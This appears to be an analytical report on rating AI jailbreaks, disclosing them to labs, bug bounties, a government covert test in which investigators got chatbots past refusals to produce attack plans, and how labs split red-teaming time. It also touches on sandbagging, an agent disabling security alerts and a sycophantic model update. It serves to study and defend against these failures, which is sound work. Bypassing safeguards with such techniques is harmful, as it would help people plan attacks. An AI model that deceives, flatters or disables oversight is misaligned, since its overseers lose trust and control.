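Even within hacking, a score for the technique barely reflects the product in which someone uses it. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that has access to a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak is far more dangerous. CNAS would partly account for this by scoring depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out itself.

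Software security has had the same problem with CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recently stopped using them to set federal repair deadlines and adopted a method that accounts for such circumstances. A lab can't know how every customer has set up its model, so it seems reasonable for the lab to score the technique and for customers to assess their own exposure, though Resilient Cyber expects that most customers won't do so.

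### What testers should look for next

Testers can use capability gain to decide where to focus before they have found any jailbreaks. Suppose a lab tries a hundred hacking tasks with a helpful-only version of its model and with the best public tools. The helpful-only version solves 60, and the public tools solve 50 of those 60. Jailbreaks that unlock the other ten are the most worrying, so testers should spend most of their effort there. They would still need to check some of the 50, in case a jailbroken model does them much faster or lets someone with less skill do them.

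Once testers find a jailbreak, they should first try it on the hardest tasks. If they had done this with Amazon's bypass and Fable had found vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't, the bypass would no longer have been minor. Repeated failures would have been better evidence for Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor than showing that other models could repeat Amazon's examples.

If a jailbreak provides some capability gain, testers can then assess it on the remaining axes. To measure breadth, they can apply the unchanged technique to an unrelated kind of attack. To measure ease of weaponization, they can give written instructions to someone with little jailbreaking experience and see how long that person takes to produce a working attack in an isolated environment. To estimate discoverability, they can ask a second team that hasn't seen the technique to try to find it.

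Some of these results will go out of date quickly. CNAS describes an automated method, developed by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, that improves attacks using only the model's visible responses. Such a method may find jailbreaks much faster than the specialists who once needed months, so the discoverability scores of those jailbreaks should rise. Capability gain usually falls as public tools improve. Labs should rescore unfixed jailbreaks whenever a much stronger public model or a better search method appears. They should also test combinations of these jailbreaks, because two with low scores may together allow a complete attack.

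A jailbreak's severity level affects how quickly a lab has to respond. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. Testers can help by checking early whether the lab can block the technique without blocking much legitimate work. Moussouris thought this was impossible for Amazon's technique, and the new classifier's false alarms suggest she was at least partly right.

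## What happens to failures that outsiders find?

A lab can only grade and fix a jailbreak it knows about, and many people who find jailbreaks don't work for a lab. Software companies have long handled the same problem through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and then one of them publishes the details.

Anthropic works this way when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company uses Claude to search widely used open-source programs for vulnerabilities, tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to release a fix. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the company normally aims to share the details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once there is a patch.

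The private report keeps attackers from learning about the flaw too early, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. After publication, customers know to install the patch, and other developers can check whether they have made the same mistake.

### Why jailbreaks fit this model badly

Programmers can usually stop an attack on ordinary software by fixing the faulty code. A jailbreak seldom has a single fault to correct, so a reworded version may still work after the lab blocks the reported one. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. If a finder publishes a jailbreak after 45 days, attackers may be able to adapt it even though the lab has blocked the original.

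The same jailbreak may also work on several labs' models. If the finder tells only one lab, waits for its fix and then publishes, the other labs are exposed. Software has a similar problem because many products share components. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports of such flaws, worked with all the affected companies and helped them publish together. No equivalent body has done this routinely for AI models.

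Reports about models are also harder to check than reports of software flaws. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts and a lab employee tries it ten times, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that every attempt will fail, and the lab may then close the report. The evidence can be dangerous too. A security researcher can often demonstrate a software flaw without damaging anything, but a convincing report of a biological jailbreak may have to include the harmful answer.

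When a model runs on a lab's own servers, the lab can update it for everybody at once, so it doesn't need to publish a failure to get users to install a patch. But other labs still need to know about the technique that caused the failure, and customers and governments can't judge the safeguards if they never hear when those safeguards fail.

### What 264 companies accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting rules of 264 companies that the market-research firm Gartner lists as AI vendors. The University of Edinburgh researchers searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the wider web. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

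Companies that develop their own models did better. About half mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. Someone who finds a failure in an application built on another company's model may not know which company to tell.

The table shows how often the policies explicitly included or excluded some common types of failure.

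| Type of failure | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model (stealing or copying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

Two versions of the study give the same 36% and 18% figures but differ on some others. The acceptance rate is 17% or 14% for hallucinations and 45% or 42% for harmful outputs, depending on the version. These differences don't affect the conclusions. Only seven policies mention hallucinations, so one company changing its policy would move that rate by more than three percentage points.

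Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that it rejects jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session. That helps explain the pattern in the table. Companies set up these programmes to protect customers and their data from attackers, so prompt injection fits more easily than jailbreaks, in which the customer is the attacker.

Companies also gave practical reasons. Google thought fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly, and Meta excluded results that nobody could consistently reproduce. Eight companies wanted clearer evidence of a security impact, and seven regarded some of the reported behaviour as normal for a model.

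Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents involving companies in the sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of these problems. The incident database relies heavily on the press, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy failures.

Piao and colleagues measured what companies tell researchers in advance, which may differ from what they do with a report. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. The researchers also couldn't observe private bounties or internal testing. Companies revise their policies often, with 205 AI-related changes counted between 2018 and August 2025, so any company's policy may have changed since.

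### Confidential bounties and one open channel

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the largest labs' programmes in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both pay for biological jailbreaks under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder to talk about the work.

In its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), participants had to get answers to five biology questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

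Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions, and Anthropic uses an internal rubric to set the payment according to how detailed and accurate the answers are.

Anthropic treats hacking differently. After Fable 5 returned in July, it opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of that model.

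| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Telling other affected labs | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the two confidential bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The challenges published in 2026 name only biology. Someone who gets a model to explain a chemical weapon may therefore have found a very serious failure that doesn't qualify for either reward.

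A researcher whom the labs don't accept, or who won't sign an agreement, has few safe options. Posting the jailbreak on social media would give it to criminals before the lab could respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say there is nowhere else to report a biological jailbreak safely. This may be slightly too strong, because Anthropic said in a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that, alongside its invitation-only bounty, it was accepting reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

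Even well-connected testers have trouble getting labs to fix what they find. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, labs listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

### The case against permanent secrecy

Under the older norm in software, a researcher kept quiet about a flaw for a few months but could meanwhile warn other affected companies. Anthropic's bounty agreement requires secrecy even about jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms do more to protect the labs' reputations than to protect the public. The terms also leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second lab that its model has the same weakness.

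Requiring an NDA can drive away capable people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite mostly critical reactions to OpenAI's bounty on Hacker News, an online forum for programmers, including one from a user who was interested in this kind of work but thought an NDA was a lot to ask. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable, questions why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

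Secrecy is easier to justify in biology than in ordinary software. Nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once they are online, and a jailbreak that one lab has fixed may still work elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let labs keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected labs. These changes would preserve most of an NDA's protection.

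They suspect that Anthropic's cyber channel is so much more open because of outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk. Anthropic launched it just after the government had forced Fable offline, and badly needed to show that it could handle such reports. Subject matter may also have played a part, since defenders can patch a software vulnerability that a jailbroken model reveals. But that can't justify every difference. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which governs ordinary security flaws, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other services. A company could make the same promise about biological jailbreaks without letting anyone publish any prompts.

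### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute how much effort this takes, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

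They also tried the feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, or fill in a form to report it as illegal in their country. The thumbs-down gets no acknowledgement, and the form comes with a warning that Google may not act. Neither has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, which is the information Google's engineers would need most. If Google is right that no quick fix exists, it has a reason not to promise one, but it should still accept the report because a lab can warn its monitoring staff about a technique long before it knows how to block it.

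SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and somebody at the company may have acted on his message, but he had no way to find out.

### The government's covert test

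The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, describes how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced information that could help someone plan an attack in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals and account suspensions, but investigators got around them with common techniques.

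GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). The investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. They then checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable.

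The plans also had mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with ordinary research, so the tests didn't show how much the chatbots would help an attacker. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. It also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the companies.

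The companies mostly pointed to their safeguards and said that their products had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI added that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026)). OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 responses and reported more refusals and safer answers. It also said Astra refused the prompts behind three responses that had fallen short of its policies, but nobody outside OpenAI has verified any of these results.

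OpenAI judged the responses individually, and three bad ones out of 325 would be a failure rate below 1%. GAO instead judged the plan that a person could assemble from many responses. An answer about public events in a city is harmless on its own, but a patient attacker could combine dozens of permitted answers like it and would need only a few prohibited ones to go with them.

GAO sensibly withheld its prompts and methods from the public, and didn't reveal which chatbot had produced which plan, to avoid helping others repeat the tests. But Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. The companies did see some of the material. OpenAI had enough to replay GAO's requests, and FedScoop reports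 that one company discussed more than 300 prompts with GAO. Without the exact conversation, though, a lab can't tell whether a newer model would resist the technique or just hasn't been exposed to it.

The companies also couldn't rely on their monitoring to learn what had happened. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether this was a safety measure or an error.

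### A standard report and a place to send it

Piao and colleagues cite earlier calls for a standard way to report AI flaws, legal protection for researchers, and a system for passing reports between companies that use the same model. A standard report would be most useful if it gave the exact model and date, the settings, the full conversation, and how many times the technique was tried and how many times it worked. If the jailbreak described earlier works 5% of the time, a lab that knows this will try it about 59 times without success before concluding with 95% confidence that the problem is gone, while a lab that receives only a screenshot doesn't know the rate and may stop after ten tries.

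Researchers need legal protection because searching for harmful answers usually breaks a lab's terms of use. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of it in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. But a researcher can't be sure the promise covers jailbreaks if the same policy puts them out of scope. The promise should also protect jailbreak researchers' accounts, since losing an account can end their research just as a lawsuit can.

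Barton-Cooper and Gleave's most ambitious proposal is an independent clearing house. It would check who the submitters are, grade their findings, and tell all affected labs and the relevant parts of government at the same time. The labs would then have a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards, the researchers could claim credit and a reward paid by the labs, and the clearing house would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long the fixes took.

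The arrangement would remove much of the difficulty of applying coordinated disclosure to models, because the public could learn that a safeguard had failed without learning how. The labs would get the full conversation, which is what Anthropic asked GAO for. A deadline could still apply to a jailbreak with no lasting fix, since the finder would publish only its existence and the lab's response time. But the clearing house would need much better security than a typical bounty platform, because it would hold working jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects, and spies and criminals would have a strong reason to break in.

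A small version already exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source program released in July 2026 by a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it sends reports of AI flaws into the existing process at CERT/CC, which has decades of experience in getting rival companies to fix a shared problem. But the project is at an early stage, and it can't require a lab to respond. A lab that considers jailbreaks out of scope, or fears that a written record will be used against it in court, could ignore a report from CERT/CC as easily as an email.

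### What labs have to find for themselves

Until that changes, a lab's reporting rules are a good guide to what its staff should test. If Google doesn't accept jailbreak reports, its internal testers have to search harder for jailbreaks than they would with thousands of outsiders helping. OpenAI and Anthropic can expect some outside help with biology, but they need to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons more thoroughly themselves. Almost every company has to look for its models' hallucinations itself.

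A lab also shouldn't treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety. If it receives forty reports of prompt injection and none of chemical jailbreaks, that may be because it pays for the first and has no form for reporting the second. It may also not hear about weaknesses that its model shares with a competitor's, because a finder who has signed the competitor's NDA may believe that the contract forbids a warning. The lab therefore has to test publicly known techniques and look for the rest itself.

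A lab could adapt GAO's tests by giving someone with no special knowledge of its safeguards a paid account, a search engine and two working days to assemble a plan, then having experts judge the plan as a whole. It should also send a few realistic jailbreak reports through its own public channels, without warning the people who read them, and check whether any reach someone who can fix the problem.

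## How does a disclosure policy set the priorities?

A lab's disclosure policy affects which failures its own staff look for. The policy covers which findings the lab shares, with whom, when and in how much detail. The lab chooses some of it, and some comes from laws or from agreements with other companies. The lab's rules for outsiders also affect which failures people report to it.

### From promises to tests

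Suppose the company behind the email assistant tells customers that hostile emails hijack it less than 1% of the time. A tester who hijacks it with 5% of hostile emails would refute that claim, so the company needs to run the test before a customer or a journalist does. If the company had said only that it takes security seriously, no result could have proved it wrong, and its testers would not have known what to look for.

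If a lab has promised to warn other labs about problems it finds, such as universal jailbreaks, they will take its silence as a sign that it hasn't found any. But a lab that never looked would be silent too, so how much they can infer from silence depends on how likely the lab's search was to find a problem if there was one.

Let *q* be the probability, before testing, that the model has the failure, and *s* the probability that the search finds it if it exists. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the model has the failure is

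*q*(1 − *s*) / (*q*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *q*)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular flaw, and a lab searches for it and finds nothing. If the search had a 10% chance of detecting the flaw, the chance that the model has it falls only to about 47%, but if the search had a 90% chance, it falls to about 9%. Readers therefore need to know how the lab searched as well as what it found.

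A lab's promises determine which failures it has to look for, and it has to look harder the more confident its statements are. If it lacks the resources for that search, it should promise less.

### How many trials a promise needs

For failures that testers can sample at random, the required amount of testing is easy to calculate. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

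*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1%.

| Promised maximum failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

In practice the email company should plan to test more than 300 emails. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, its promise is correct, but a test of 300 emails has only about a 22% chance of producing no failures. A single failure in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the company then has to test more emails or weaken the promise. A promise ten times as strict needs ten times as many trials, so strict promises make most sense for failures such as wrong drug doses, where even a 0.1% rate would be too high.

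### Why the bound fails against an adaptive attacker

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose testers draw 300 hostile emails at random from a large collection and none works. They can conclude that fewer than 1% of the emails in the collection would work. But an adaptive attacker will write new emails, as Google DeepMind's attacker did against Gemini.

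The rule also limits only the average failure rate, while an attacker looks for the worst case. If one wording in 10,000 always makes the model fail and the others never do, a test of 300 random wordings would probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time.

Even without an adaptive attacker, similar trials can make a test look larger than it is. If testers write 300 emails from ten templates, and the emails from each template all succeed or fail together, they have effectively run only ten trials. The true share of templates that work could then be as high as 26%.

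A lab can instead make a promise about how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Suppose skilled testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour. If they find none in *T* hours, the same calculation gives a rate below about 3/*T* per hour, so finding one takes more than *T*/3 hours on average. For example, 300 unsuccessful hours would support a claim that such testers need more than 100 hours on average. This applies only to attackers who are no better than the testers and have the same tools and access. The constant rate is a simplification, because testers learn as they go.

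### Who needs to know what

Different audiences use a lab's findings for different decisions, so promises to them lead to different tests.

| Audience | What it has to decide | What a lab could promise to tell it | Targets to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public and customers | Whether to trust the product | How often the finished product gets hijacked, refuses needlessly or makes harmful mistakes | Prompt injection, over-refusal, harmful outputs that nobody sought |
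| Governments | Whether the model threatens public safety | The most the model can do, and how well the safeguards hold | Dangerous capabilities, jailbreaks |
| Other labs | Whether their own models have the same weakness | Which techniques worked, in enough detail to repeat them | Jailbreaks, prompt injection |
| Deployers, the businesses that build products on the model | What to let the model do, and which limits to add | Failure rates for each tool and subject | Prompt injection, over-refusal, harmful outputs that nobody sought |

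Different audiences may need different tests of the same target. A customer of the email assistant mainly needs one injection rate for the finished product. A deployer needs separate rates for email, browsing and coding, because a model's vulnerability depends on what it is connected to. Another lab needs a working example, so testers who find a jailbreak have to record it carefully and try it several times.

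### What the existing duties cover

The most detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it goes far beyond current industry practice.

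Companies that sign must always examine four risks: loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their testers must be at least as good at eliciting a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also try to prevent sandbagging and test whether the safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks.

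The results go to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model is on the market, and only national security law can justify redactions. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to the risks, explain how testers elicited it, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random samples stop a company from choosing only flattering transcripts, but if a problem appears in 10% of transcripts, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five will contain it. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

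The public gets a summary, and only if the risks make one necessary. A lab that planned its testing around that summary would probably do too little testing to satisfy the AI Office.

The chapter never names prompt injection. It mentions over-refusal only indirectly, in a preamble that encourages companies to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. It lists made-up information, bias and unreliability among the possible sources of large-scale risk. Harmful outputs that nobody tried to elicit can also count as serious incidents. A company must file a report within 10 days if its model is involved in a death, and within 15 days if it is involved in serious harm to someone's health. For example, the company would have to report a death that resulted from the assistant's wrong summary of a doctor's letter.

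California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Since January 2026, the law has required the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

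The law also gives some promises legal force. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had hardly tested a claim might struggle to show that the claim was reasonable.

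Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm. Legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers may therefore not have to report a jailbreak as an incident if testers find it before anyone misuses it. For testers, the frameworks and risk assessments matter more, because a developer has to produce them before anything goes wrong.

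New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Labs also have commitments to one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the Jailbreak Rating Framework, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities in fields such as weapons and hacking, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks by February 2026.

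The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies in an information-sharing agreement. The agreement lets them warn one another about shared weaknesses, but they may use what they learn only for safety and security, which includes improving their own red teaming. SpaceXAI isn't on the list, although the forum plans to include other developers. The forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses and early warning signs better than formal incident reports do, so the agreement could cover failures that a law leaves out.

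| Target | EU code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not named | Not named | Possibly, as an "adversarial input" |
| Dangerous capability | Yes | Yes, if the harm could be catastrophic | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Indirectly, through safeguards against catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Over-refusal | Only in the preamble | No | No |
| Harmful output that nobody sought | As a source of large-scale risk, and in serious incidents | Only in the worst cases | Not directly |

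A lab that did only what these texts require would put most of its effort into dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks. How much it tests for prompt injection, over-refusal and everyday harmful outputs depends mostly on what it promises its customers.

### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that governments need to know both what a model can do without its safeguards and how it behaves with them. The result of either evaluation affects how the other should be interpreted.

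| | The released model refuses dangerous requests | The released model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable version |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | Possibly safe on the company's servers, if nobody can steal the model or remove its safeguards | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

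The researchers tried this on four models from 2024. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models seldom refused. They then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 and Claude complied with 10% to 15%. Reporting only refusals would have made o1 and Claude look about equally safe, although o1 had more knowledge that an attacker could use. The difference between o1 and GPT-4o would not have appeared in a report on knowledge alone.

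What a government should conclude depends on which scores on the chemistry questions it considers too dangerous. If 60% is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before release. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, GPT-4o's compliance was mainly a warning about its successors. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that their thresholds were arbitrary. The questions also tested knowledge, which is only part of the ability to make a weapon.

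One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that its model is safe, such as evidence that it can't help with a weapon or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing both is useful even when one result already justifies release, because testing should also help companies and governments prepare for what comes next. Testing refusals in a harmless model shows whether the safeguards are likely to work on a more dangerous one, and testing the abilities behind strong safeguards shows how bad a successful attack would be.

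Another objection is that someone could steal a version of a model made without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with this, but labs should still count theft as a risk of the policy.

A lab that adopts the proposal has to elicit the full abilities of a helpful-only version of its model, the released model's answers to direct dangerous requests, and the released model's behaviour under jailbreaks and other attempts to get around its safeguards. Because of the elicitation gap, the first result is only a lower bound on the model's abilities, and the third can't rule out a jailbreak that nobody has found. Poor testing makes all three results look better, so a lab that tests both versions carelessly can report a low number for each and look very safe.

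Bowen and colleagues reviewed companies' reports and found that few covered both versions. They considered OpenAI's report on o1 the best example. They also praised a draft of the EU code for requiring the comparison but warned that later drafts might drop it. The final code keeps the requirement.

### What testers are told to look for

A lab turns the promises in its disclosure policy into instructions for testers, and the wording can change what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from one sentence to more than five hundred words. Some gave testers only the goal of making the model behave badly, while others defined each kind of harm in detail.

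The researchers then simulated red teaming with a language model as the attacker. They took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version. The researchers tried these prompts on five open models, and another language model judged the 20,812 usable answers.

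Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% with formal definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by about 1.31.

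More specific instructions sometimes led to fewer successes. When the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, 13.9% of attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When the instructions specified help with making a particular poison, the rate fell to 5.3%, probably because the model has stronger safeguards on that subject. But a government that wants to know about poisons needs the second figure. If testers can choose any physical harm, they may get a higher success rate by choosing easier ones.

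Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't establish the absence of harms that testers weren't asked to find. A lab that has promised to report on chemical weapons therefore has to mention them in its instructions to testers. It should probably give examples and not just copy a legal definition, although the evidence for this is weaker. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so other differences between those instructions may explain part of the effect. The testers were all simulated, and people may react differently. The effects were also modest, since the statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

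### Dividing 1,000 hours

Suppose a lab is about to release a general assistant with access to email, a browser and programming tools. The lab has 1,000 hours of skilled testers' time, in addition to its automated tests, and is considering two disclosure policies.

Under the severe-risk policy, the lab tells governments the most its model can do in biology, chemistry and hacking, with and without safeguards. It also tells governments and other labs about any universal jailbreak, and it claims that skilled testers need more than 100 hours on average to find one.

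Under the product policy, the lab publishes how often its assistant gets hijacked, refuses needlessly and makes harmful mistakes. For biology and hacking, it says only whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and it makes a weaker claim about jailbreaks.

| Target | Severe-risk policy | Product policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 hours | 300 hours |
| Dangerous capabilities | 450 hours | 200 hours |
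| Jailbreaks | 300 hours | 120 hours |
| Over-refusal | 50 hours | 180 hours |
| Harmful outputs that nobody sought | 100 hours | 200 hours |

Under the severe-risk policy, the lab needs 150 hours in each of three fields to measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that experts need at least 100 hours to probe a model in one field, and the other 50 are for repeating the tests with safeguards on. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations, or about 160 hours for one person working full time. Under the product policy, the lab promises less detail and covers only two fields, so it allots 100 hours to each. It should not offer reassurance about chemistry, because nobody has tested the model in that field.

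By the *T*/3 rule, the claim about jailbreaks needs 300 hours of unsuccessful testing. With 120 hours, the lab could claim only that skilled testers need more than 40 hours on average. If testers find a universal jailbreak under either policy, the lab has to fix it and start counting the hours again.

Prompt injection gets more time under the product policy because the lab has to publish separate rates for email, browsing and coding. The lab gives adaptive testers 100 hours for each. The severe-risk policy doesn't require the lab to publish these rates, so its testers look only for injections that could make the assistant take part in a serious cyberattack.

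To measure over-refusal under the product policy, experts check 900 harmless requests, 300 each from medicine, biology and security. At 12 minutes per request, this takes 180 hours. Under the severe-risk policy, the lab makes no promise about over-refusal but still spends 50 hours on it, since a model that refuses everything would do very well in the jailbreak tests.

Under the product policy, the lab reviews 600 ordinary conversations, spending 20 minutes on each. If none contains a dangerous mistake, the lab can say that such mistakes occur in fewer than about 0.5% of similar conversations. Under the severe-risk policy, testers spend their 100 hours looking for rarer but more serious behaviour, such as an agent disabling security alerts.

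Neither policy is obviously right. A lab that signed the EU code couldn't adopt the product policy as it stands, because the code also requires work on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control and manipulation. The lab would have to pay for more hours or cut back on its promises to customers.

### Should expected harm decide instead?

Someone could object that a lab should first ask how much harm each failure could cause and how likely testers are to find and fix it, then spend the next hour of testing where it would prevent the most harm. If promises set the priorities, the lab will test for the failures it has promised to report and neglect others that may be just as dangerous. For example, a disclosure policy that didn't mention sycophancy would not have given OpenAI a reason to test for it before the GPT-4o update.

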